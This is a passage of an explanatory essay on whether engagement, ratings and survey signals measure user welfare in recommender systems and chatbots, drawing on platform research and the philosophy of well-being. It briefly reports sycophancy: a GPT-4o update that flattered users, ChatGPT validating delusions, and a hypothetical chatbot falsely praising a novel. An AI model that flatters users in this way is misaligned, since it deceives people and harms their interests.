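# Self-reported satisfaction as the measure of welfare in deployed AI systems

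## What do recommenders and chatbots record about how their users are doing?

Companies that run recommender systems and chatbots record how people respond to these products to judge whether their users are well served. Some records come from what users say in star ratings, thumbs-up ratings and survey answers. Others come from what users do, such as coming back the next day, which companies take as a sign that users are content. These records are commonly called satisfaction signals. Whether they are a good guide to welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, is a separate and harder question.

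A recommender system picks a few items to show each user from far more than anyone could look through. According to Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the system gathers posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models then predict how the user will react to each post, and the system sorts the posts by a combined score. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, uses a large language model to write an answer to whatever the user types.

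### The signals

**Engagement** is any action on the product, such as a click, a like, a minute of watching or a message to a chatbot. The company logs these actions and has to infer from them whether users are content. In a 2021 blog post on its recommendations, YouTube described how unreliable that inference can be. It had taken a click as a strong sign that a viewer would find a video satisfying, until it learned in 2011 that people click on a promising title, find the wrong thing and move on. It added watch time as a signal in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, because people stay up late watching random videos. Companies sometimes use words for feelings to describe such behaviour. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists a prediction of how likely you are to "enjoy" a post, based on likes, comments, reshares, time spent and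 the type of media.

**Retention** is whether users come back, which companies count by day, week or month. It is not self-report, because users can return without saying how their last visit went. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the usual reasoning, which is that people returning shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often a fair inference, but people also return out of habit or because their employer expects them to use the tool, and retention counts don't distinguish between these reasons.

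**Thumbs, hearts and star ratings** are a thin form of self-report, because users give a one-click judgement and usually no reason. Other users can often see a like on a feed, so it is partly a social gesture, and platforms generally count it as engagement. Other users don't see a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years. It separates the conversation from the user's ID before using it and may train models on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the whole conversation around a thumbs click may be used for training even if the user has opted out of training in general.

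**Item-level surveys** ask about one piece of content or one answer. Facebook asks whether a post was "worth your time", and Meta uses the replies to predict what else people will find worthwhile. YouTube asks for one to five stars and counts only videos rated four or five towards what it calls "valued watchtime". These surveys are self-report, but unlike with thumbs, the company starts the exchange. The fullest public account of them is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. According to the paper, a company typically shows such a survey to a random sample of users, whereas a small fraction of users produce most of the engagement. Workshop participants said they struggled to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which may be why one YouTube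 survey ran from "not good" through three grades of good to "absolutely outstanding".

**User-level surveys** ask about a person's overall experience of the product, their attitudes or their life. Meta's TRIPS survey asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation, among other things, in the past seven days. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* calls this a "product satisfaction metric". The survey records only the rating, and Anthropic rules out using it to train models, though it can use thumbs ratings for training.

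**User controls and reports** are instructions. A Facebook user can hide a post, snooze a friend, or press "show less", which temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it. The company stores the choice and may also treat it as a sign of displeasure. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls other than following and unfollowing. Reports of rule-breaking are even harder to interpret, because some people file them to demote content they don't want others to see.

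### Where a signal becomes a goal

The claim that a platform "maximises" engagement or satisfaction can mean four different things, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish by where in the company the metric is used. The two middle levels in the table below rely on experiments. An **A/B test** gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results, usually over a week or two. A **holdout group** is a set of users whom the company keeps on an older version for months, so that slow effects have time to appear.

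| Level | On a feed | Nearest equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue | Dashboard figures such as return visits and thumbs rates |
| Holdout goal | Change over 6–12 months against users without the new features | Retention in separate groups of users |
| Launch test | Change in clicks or views over 1–2 weeks | A/B test before release |
| Weight in the ranking formula | Predicted chance of a click or a survey answer | Reward signal in training |

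The same change can have opposite short-term and long-term effects on a metric. When YouTube pushed down videos that it classed as "trashy", watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout group. A two-week launch test based on watch time would have led YouTube to reject the change.

At the lowest level, chatbots are instead trained to raise a score called a **reward signal**. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The ratings depend partly on whether users like the responses, and also on considerations such as correctness and safety. Before release, OpenAI also runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

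Engineers can reorder a feed's next batch of posts by changing a weight. A chatbot's reward signal shapes the model during training, before anyone talks to it, so undoing its effect takes more training or a return to an older model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes one intermediate design, in which a chatbot drafts several replies, scores each with a model built to raise engagement, and sends the user the top one, much as a feed ranks posts. The chatbot's developers first compared versions on conversation length. When a version beat the previous best, they then compared retention in two groups of at least 10,000 new users.

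### From a click to a chatbot's training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how heart reactions from users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, became a reward signal for training it. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs, which Meta AI also collects, because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. Among new users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. For ChatGPT, OpenAI did use thumbs data, adding it as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

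Users can hold a finger on a chatbot's answer and pick a heart, which they do on about one message in a thousand. Each training record holds the answer, the prompt, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart or 0 if it didn't. A user who got exactly what they needed and closed the app without reacting is therefore recorded the same way as one who left annoyed. The researchers raised the share of hearts to 10% in a set of a million records and used it to train a model that estimates the probability that an answer will get a heart.

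That estimate became one of three reward signals. The score for helpfulness came from a **preference model**, which learns from pairs of answers that paid annotators have compared. It gives each answer a number $r$, and training adjusts the numbers so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

fits the annotators' choices: the wider the gap, the surer the prediction. A third model scored safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and the team tried the heart score at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The chatbot then wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the best score.

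An A/B test then compared the three versions on at least a million prompts each. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to roughly 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. Hearts were therefore both training data and the measure of success. Han and colleagues also propose using the predicted heart score, alongside other checks, to help decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, that score had correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live use.

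### From a survey answer to a video feed

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process at TikTok. Between videos, some users see a card asking whether they like what they recently watched, don't like it, or neither. TikTok stores "I don't like it" as a positive example for a model that predicts dislike, and stores the other two answers as negative examples. These labels therefore don't distinguish users who liked what they watched from users who were indifferent.

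Few users answer about any given video, so the model fills the gaps. It takes features of the user and the video and estimates how likely that user would be to give each answer, including for people who never saw the card. Such estimates can be weak. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held put the typical correlation between predicted and actual survey answers at around 0.2. TikTok's ranking formula then adds the predictions to everything else:

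$$\text{final score} = \sum_i w_i \cdot p(\text{survey answer}_i) + \text{other scores}$$

Here each $w_i$ is a weight that the company chooses, and the other scores include the predicted chance of a like or a follow. In an invented example, the weight on predicted dislike is −1. A video with 0.50 from the other scores and a 0.20 chance of dislike has a total score of 0.30. A video with 0.45 from the other scores and a 0.05 chance of dislike totals 0.40, so it ranks higher. The system shows the user the top eight to ten videos.

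When TikTok tested changes to the model, one improved version cut the rate at which users pressed "dislike" by 0.81% in an A/B test, and a long-run comparison showed retention up by 0.01%. TikTok also monitors the "survey like rate", the share of submitted survey answers that say "like". Yu and colleagues support this measure by reporting that it correlates strongly with daily active users. Han and colleagues likewise chose the heart for its link to retention. Both companies therefore justified their self-report measures partly by their link to visits.

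### Three things called satisfaction

"Satisfaction" can mean liking one answer or video, being content with a product, or being satisfied with one's life. A heart on an answer means, at most, that the user liked that answer, while a question about a whole session measures contentment with the product. Neither measures satisfaction with life, since a person can enjoy every video in an evening, think well of the app and still be unhappy with how their life is going. Because the same word covers all three, a company that measures the first can easily sound as if it were reporting the third.

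Cunningham and colleagues treat product satisfaction and life satisfaction as separate measures. In one case they cite, Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% relative to a holdout group, but a survey of 100,000 people, also with a holdout group, found no difference in general well-being. Feeds could still affect well-being, since experiments on individual users miss some effects and small ones are hard to detect, but the result does mean that a gain in one measure cannot be counted as a gain in the other.

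### Evidence of welfare, or a definition of it

A company can treat a rising score as evidence that its users are better off. That evidence can mislead, so it makes sense to check it against other evidence. Or the company can define being better off as having a higher score, in which case no finding could show that users became worse off as the score went up.

Hardly anyone states the second view outright, but some descriptions come close to it. Han and colleagues write that they "do not claim to directly optimize ground-truth user satisfaction" and call hearts practical proxies, but shortly afterwards they describe the same set-up as a way to optimise for "real user satisfaction". YouTube's help pages list long-term viewer satisfaction as one of the two goals of its algorithm, but YouTube said in a 2021 post that it does not want to recommend flat-Earth videos even to people who report being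 very satisfied by them. Its stated reason is the quality of the information, which is not quite the same as the viewer's own good. OpenAI treated feedback as evidence after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, which users in its A/B test had seemed to like, and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

A ranking formula sorts by the score it is given, and training raises the reward it is given, so in both the signal serves as the definition of welfare, whatever the company believes about it. It remains evidence of welfare only as long as people keep comparing it with something else. Some philosophers hold that welfare consists in being satisfied, but they mean satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which hearts and star ratings don't measure.

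## Why did these signals become the working definition of welfare?

YouTube and Facebook have each changed the main metric they optimize, because optimizing the old one promoted things users didn't want. Both companies replaced it with something they could still measure within their own product. Such metrics are cheap to collect, show changes within a one- or two-week test, and tend to rise along with revenue. They also let a company say that it is giving people what they chose. Surveys about how people's lives are going cost more, take longer, and rarely detect the effect of any single change.

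### YouTube: from clicks to predicted answers

In 2011 YouTube launched a machine-learning system that recommended videos to get as many views as possible, and views went up a lot. But when the team looked at whole visits, they found that some visits with more views seemed to be the worst experiences, engineering director Cristos Goodrow told Tandon in *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*. One viewer who wanted to see a boxing match clicked on four videos before finding the fight. Each unwanted video counted as a view, so the system recommended more of them.

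In March 2012 YouTube switched its target to watch time, knowing that views would drop sharply. Goodrow argued that people's time is precious to them, so if they spend more of it on YouTube, YouTube must be giving them more value. In a post that September, YouTube said of longer viewing that "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". YouTube also mentioned more revenue for its partners, and noted that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube a lot of room to grow. As evidence that the change had worked, it said that people were clicking less and watching more. Watch time was an improvement on clicks because it stopped rewarding misleading thumbnails, but a rise in watch time can't show that watch time measures happiness.

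YouTube later added star-rating surveys because it had come to doubt that inference. Like TikTok, it uses a model to predict the answers of people who never gave one, and it said in 2021 that it tests these predictions against real answers held back from training. This test checks whether the model can predict star ratings, but not whether the ratings reflect how viewers are doing. By 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's Todd Beaupré was describing the aim as understanding how viewers feel as well as what they do.

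### Facebook: "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's change of target had a public explanation and an internal one. In public, Mark Zuckerberg said that using social media to connect with people goes along with long-term happiness and health, while passively watching videos may not. He added that "helping people connect is more important than maximizing the time they spend on Facebook", as WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook, and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) reported. The internal explanation was that users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to leaked documents from late 2017 described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook built a new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), in just over a month.

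Facebook set the weights by combining what users said they valued with what kept them posting. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would then write. The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, 15 for replying to an event invitation, and 30 for a "significant" comment, which meant roughly one with at least five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points whether it was kind or furious. A reshare without text scored five times as much as a like, even though many people in the survey had put a low value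 on having their posts reshared.

According to an internal note from 2019, MSI raised likes, comments, daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Zuckerberg had publicly welcomed a fall in time spent of about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, but that fall happened in late 2017, before the new ranking began, and came partly from changes to video recommendations.

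In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and that it could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September it was using a mix of the two in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions". A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that a significant amount of research had gone into MSI, and there is no reason to think that the interest in well-being was fake. But in these documents, Facebook kept judging MSI by whether it made people use Facebook more.

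### Cost, speed and revenue

A company can log a click at almost no cost and with no extra effort from the user. In 2021 YouTube said its recommendation system learned from over 80 billion signals a day. It runs millions of surveys a month, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*, a tiny number compared with the clicks. Each survey also interrupts someone, so a company can't send more whenever it wants a more precise answer.

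Speed matters because a team that wants to launch a feature usually has only a week or two of test data. Clicks and visits respond within that time, but a change in someone's sleep or friendships may take months to show, and by then the product has changed again. Effects on behaviour can also reverse, sometimes much more slowly than watch time did when YouTube pushed down "trashy" videos. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that ranked some users' feeds with fewer of the terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A company that waited two years for every result could release very little, so most decisions rest on the early numbers.

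The signals also suit the companies' business interests. Zuckerberg told investors that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching, because people will put up with an advert to see something they care about. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said that users whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term, and concluded that "our goals are aligned with yours". This is often true, since people tend to leave products that waste their time. YouTube gave up a fifth of its views overnight, expecting better recommendations to benefit it later, and they did.

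Revenue also affects which signals companies keep. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of item-level survey answers had correlated with long-term retention, though other surveys had not. If a company keeps the questions that predict return visits and drops the rest, its surveys will agree with its visit counts, and that agreement will look like independent confirmation. The dropped questions might have been the ones that identified users who keep coming back but wish they didn't.

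### How many answers a well-being survey needs

A company that cared only about well-being would still struggle to measure it in a launch test. Cunningham and colleagues report that large ranking changes typically move broad measures, such as life satisfaction or political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) Even the 0.5% rise in top satisfaction answers after Facebook's 2018 change was tiny. If 20% of users had given that answer before the change, 20.1% would have given it afterwards.

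The number of answers needed to detect such effects follows from a standard formula. Suppose that two groups of $n$ people answer a survey and the true difference between their averages is $d$ standard deviations. Chance alone makes the measured difference wobble by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is its standard error. By convention, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which chance produces only 5% of the time when there is no real effect. For a real effect to clear that bar in 80% of tests, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So $d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives

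$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of answers needed. The last column below assumes that 1% of the people contacted reply.

| True effect ($d$) | Answers per group | People contacted per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4,356 | 436,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 627,000 |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 15.7 million |
| 0.006 | 435,556 | 43.6 million |

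The first row is roughly the effect of leaving Facebook for a while. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the others $25 to stay off for one. They then asked everyone how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The five extra weeks away from Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The Instagram figure was 0.041, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

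A tweak to the ranking formula presumably has a much smaller effect than removing Facebook from someone's life for five weeks. If the effect were a tenth as large, the company would need what the last row of the table shows for that tweak alone.

The 1% reply rate is an assumption, but a plausible one. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) quotes the researchers behind the deactivation experiment acknowledging that fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed it. An ordinary survey should get more replies, because that experiment asked people to give up their accounts. Even at a 5% reply rate, detecting an effect of 0.01 would require contacting about 3.1 million people per group. The formula also assumes that people who reply resemble those who don't, and a bigger sample wouldn't correct the error if that assumption is false.

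Behavioural data covers far more people than surveys do. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users at the end of 2017, so a test on two groups of 1% each would have included 14 million people per group. The company has a visit count for each of them, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.001 standard deviations. If 1% of the same people answered a survey, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be ten times larger. So an ordinary launch test will often show clearly whether visits changed, but not whether well-being did. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook document that described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

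That is a good reason not to use a well-being survey to choose between two button designs, but it doesn't justify concluding that the product has no effect on well-being, and neither does a null result. Facebook's null result on well-being after the switch to MSI came from 100,000 people. If half of them were in the holdout group, the survey could reliably detect effects down to about 0.018 standard deviations. The result counts in Facebook's favour because it makes a large average harm from the ranking change unlikely. But the survey would probably have missed an average effect of 0.01, and a small average can hide larger losses among some users. Allcott and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average psychological intervention improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. If just under 4% of users had a loss of that size and no one else changed, the average loss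 would be 0.01. On a platform with 1.4 billion daily users, that is more than 50 million people.

A holdout also can't detect changes that reach both groups. According to an internal note that Metz describes, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of MSI. Users in the holdout group could see those posts too, since the party wrote them for everyone. If the posts made people miserable, they would have done so in both groups, and the measured difference would have been close to zero.

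Workshop participants had more success with narrow questions. One platform said it could reduce how often teenagers reported unwanted contact from strangers, but that raising general well-being was quite difficult. A team that has to show results in six months will sensibly pick the narrow question, so over time the company collects many measures of specific experiences and little information about whether people are better off overall.

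### Letting users decide

A company that follows clicks and ratings can say that it isn't deciding what is good for anyone. When Facebook had to choose which news publishers to promote in January 2018, it announced in *News Feed FYI* that it would favour those that "the community" rated as trustworthy (Mosseri, 2018). This position is convenient for a company that would otherwise have to defend its own judgement to people who disagree about politics, and it has a respectable anti-paternalist argument behind it.

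It rests on the assumption that what people do shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine what happens when this is false, using a model of a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has a deliberate side and an impulsive side. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Each item it wants is worth $v$, compared with $W$ for whatever else the user could be doing. But after any item there is also a probability $p$ that impulse carries the user straight on to the next one, whether or not the deliberate side has had enough. Working through the basic version, the expected value of a visit is

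$$\frac{v - W}{1-q} \;-\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,W$$

The first part is the net value of the items the user wanted, and the second is the loss from the items they kept watching after they had had enough.

With the invented values $q = 0.9$, $v = 1.2$ and $W = 1$, the average visit without any impulse lasts 10 items and is worth +2. If the platform then finds content tempting enough to raise $p$ to 0.5, the visit lasts 11 items and is worth +1. At 0.8, it would last 14 items and be worth −2. A platform that treats longer visits as a sign of happier users would see each step up to the break-even point as progress. Past that point, the user's deliberate side stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this fits a familiar pattern in which heavy users suddenly quit. All of this happens even though the platform in the model has no profit motive.

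The model also offers a decent argument for using retention. In the model, impulse keeps people scrolling, but they decide deliberately whether to come back, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than an extra half hour of scrolling. The argument fails for someone who opens an app by reflex while waiting for a lift, because they never made that decision.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025 and 2026

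In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI makes much the same distinction. It rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Alongside return visits, it prefers to look at whether people did what they came for. Doing so is closer to a benefit, but much harder to log than a visit.

According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates became the key success metrics under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and OpenAI aimed to raise the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This doesn't contradict the August statement, which openly mentions return visits, but it makes those visits weaker evidence that people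 find the product useful. Once a team has a deadline for raising the number of daily users, a rise may also come from a warmer tone or more notifications.

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight (Geo News, 2026). In nearly half of the teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that over 80% of teenagers with sessions longer than three hours had made at least one request related to learning.

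These figures are reassuring if the worry is that most teenagers spend their evenings talking to a chatbot. Concern about teenagers' heavy use has become expensive for technology companies. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the two apps to be addictive. But the figures all measure use, and it is hard to infer from them how the teenagers are doing. The figure for break reminders needs a comparison with similar conversations where no reminder appeared, because many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. A single question about homework is little evidence about the rest of a three-hour session. In 2012 YouTube treated more minutes as a sign of happier viewers, while OpenAI here presents few minutes as good news. Either interpretation might be right for a given person, but you can't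 determine which from the number of minutes.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a report on the chatbot's behavior. Its staff used more than a dozen test accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. They found that the teen version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all, and didn't reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help. OpenAI disputed the findings, saying that parental controls can take hours to activate and that much of the testing may have finished before they did. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none of those produced a timely alert either. So few accounts can't show how often this happens to real teenagers. But an alert could be missed in a ten-minute chat, and OpenAI's usage figures would count that chat as healthy.

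## Is a satisfied user a better-off user?

Whether a satisfied user is better off depends partly on what well-being is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, and many social scientists use a fourth, life satisfaction. A high rating can be evidence of welfare on any of the four, but the strength of that evidence depends on factors such as what the user knew and when the company asked.

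### Four theories and one five-star rating

A hypothetical user has spent six years writing a novel that is still far from ready for publishers. She shows it to a chatbot, which tells her it is ready, and she gives the session five stars.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The user enjoyed the conversation, so a hedonist can accept her five stars as a measure of how good the session was for her, even though her pleasure rested on a mistake. But a hedonist counts pleasure and pain over a whole life, and she gave the rating before forty publishers turned her down, so it leaves out any pain those rejections caused.

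The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they most value, such as writing a great novel, without their ever finding out that they are plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, points out that the example is hard to judge, because anyone who imagines the machine will also worry about power failures and sadistic operators. He also thinks it would be puritanical to hold that an evening of illusion is always worse for someone than an evening of reality, and this is a fair defence of watching silly videos. But people who discover that their achievements were a deception tend to feel hurt and angry, which Sumner takes as a sign that they cared about how things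 were as well as how they seemed.

Desire theories account for that reaction. On these views, welfare is getting what you want, and a desire is fulfilled only if the thing you want happens. The novelist wants to have written a good book, so her five stars show that she is content, but her desire is still unfulfilled. Economists came to favour desire theories because choices reveal desires and are much easier to observe than pleasure. Companies that treat clicks as preferences reason the same way.

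Fulfilling a person's desire doesn't always benefit them. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you want it badly every morning and suffer if you go without. If welfare were simply the number of desires fulfilled, taking up the drug would improve your life. By the same measure, so would an app that created an urge to check it every morning, and its retention figures would look excellent. One way to fix this measure is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Another is to count only the desires people would have if they knew the relevant facts.

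On the life satisfaction view, people's lives go well when they judge that their lives are going well. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that this is the same theory as the one about desires for one's life as a whole, and that it is the only kind of theory on which individuals decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Of the four theories, this one gives the least support to the ratings companies collect, because users are rating a session rather than their lives.

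According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On these theories, the novelist's false belief about her book makes her worse off even if she never finds out. Many people find this elitist, so some philosophers hold a hybrid view, on which knowledge and friendship benefit only those who also enjoy or want them. If the hybrid view is right, a high rating can show that the user enjoyed something, but someone still has to check whether it was worth enjoying.

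### The case for asking people

Users know things about themselves that logs don't record, such as what they hoped to get from a session and what they would otherwise have done with the time. Surveys have repeatedly found that people who report higher life satisfaction are on average healthier, more likely to have a job, and rated as happier by their friends and relatives, so their answers reflect more than passing moods or noise. But those surveys asked about life as a whole, and the findings may not carry over to a thumbs-up.

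For Sumner, a person's own point of view also has authority, because welfare is about how well a life goes for the person living it, given their own priorities. A critic who tells a contented user that she is badly off needs a standard to judge her by, and it is reasonable to ask whose standard it is. Sumner quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who would want to remain his own master even if a "personal despot" could give him more desirable experiences than he could give himself, at least as long as the despot's record wasn't much better than his own. A company that earns money from its users' attention is especially unsuited to that role.

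This is a strong argument against overriding people's choices, but a weaker one for believing every rating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no theory of welfare has direct moral implications, so someone can have very demanding views about the good life and still oppose all paternalism. A company could therefore be right to give users the videos they ask for but wrong to claim that the videos have made them better off.

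### When satisfaction counts

Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, argues that welfare is "authentic happiness", which requires people to be satisfied with their lives. He keeps the person's authority over their own welfare, but only if their satisfaction is informed and autonomous.

*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) illustrates the information condition with a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has cheated on him, his children are nice to him so they can borrow the car, and his business partner is embezzling from the firm. *The Elements of Well-Being* makes the general point that people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about nearly everything except whether they feel satisfied.

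For Sumner, people are well informed enough when no further information about the areas of life that matter to them would change how they evaluate their lives. If the businessman learned the truth, he might conclude that his life had been a farce, or he might say that it had been great anyway, and Sumner would accept either answer. The same test works for the novelist. Once she knew what was wrong with her book, she might cut her rating to one star, or keep it at five because the conversation got her through a bad week.

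The autonomy condition deals with people whose standards have been lowered by exploitation or indoctrination, such as Sumner's hopeless beggar and dominated housewife. They may know all the facts and still report satisfaction, because they never had the chance to form values of their own. Sumner applies both conditions only to those capable of meeting them. Animals and small children have welfare simply because they can enjoy their lives or suffer.

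Petersen has some good objections. In one case, a man points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that it was a toy. Your terror depended on a false belief, so if such experiences don't count, those ten seconds weren't bad for you at all, which is very hard to accept. He also thinks it's unclear which later verdict should count. The novelist might give the session one star on the day of her first rejection and four stars a year later. Bognar (2010) objects in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism. A stock example of how far subjective theories can go is a brilliant mathematician who, fully informed about her options, wants above all to count blades of grass.

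The toy gun example suggests treating users' feelings separately from their judgments. The novelist's pleasure was real and counts for whatever pleasure is worth, but her five-star rating is poor evidence about anything she was mistaken about.

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, arrives at similar conditions without first settling what welfare is. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012), he argues that the best reason for policy to follow people's preferences is that those preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit them. Preferences are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Otherwise, he sees little reason to satisfy them.

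A satisfaction rating isn't always about the user's own welfare. A user may press thumbs-down to help the company fix a factual error, or give a video five stars because he agrees with its politics. Sarch (2015), responding to Hausman and McPherson's argument that preferences are evidence of welfare, says that someone still has to show that preferences are reliable enough evidence, or at least the best available. Anyone who uses satisfaction ratings to measure welfare has to show the same for them.

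In *Why life satisfaction is (and isn't) worth measuring*, the philosopher Daniel Haybron (2007) argues that even life satisfaction, the broadest kind of self-report, matters less than people tend to assume. One of his reasons is that being satisfied is partly an ethical stance. Someone who is seriously ill may think it right to be grateful for her life, while a healthy and successful colleague may think it wrong to settle for what he has achieved. She could then report higher satisfaction than he does while being worse off. People's answers also depend on the perspective they take, since the same life can look good compared with last year and poor compared with a neighbour's.

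### Five conditions

Putting these arguments together gives a list of what has to be true for a score to track welfare. Let $w_i$ be how well things go for person $i$ as a result of using or being affected by the product, $j_i$ that person's own judgement of it, and $f_i$ the way they turn the judgement into a number. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} f_i(j_i) \qquad\qquad \text{average welfare} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} w_i$$

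where $R$ is the set of people who answer and $A$ is everyone the product affects. The two can come apart because people misjudge how things are going for them, because they use the scale differently, or because $R$ doesn't resemble $A$. Misjudgement can itself happen in several ways, so the full list has five conditions:

1. The person knows the facts that would change their answer.
2. The product didn't create the standard by which the person judges it.
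3. The answer reflects the whole experience.
4. People use the scale alike.
5. The company hears from everyone affected, or from a fair sample of them.

A strict hedonist could drop the second condition, since contentment that comes from low standards still feels good. None of the conditions requires a company to have its own view of the good life. The first three describe circumstances in which users would stand by their answers, so a company can partly check them by asking the same people again later, or by giving them more information before asking. An anti-paternalist has no reason to object to these checks.

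### What people remember of a session

A rating at the end of a session depends on what the user remembers. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested how well such memories match the experience. In the short trial, each of 32 male students kept one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more while the researchers secretly warmed it to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half had the long trial first. Expecting a third trial, the students then chose which of the first two to repeat.

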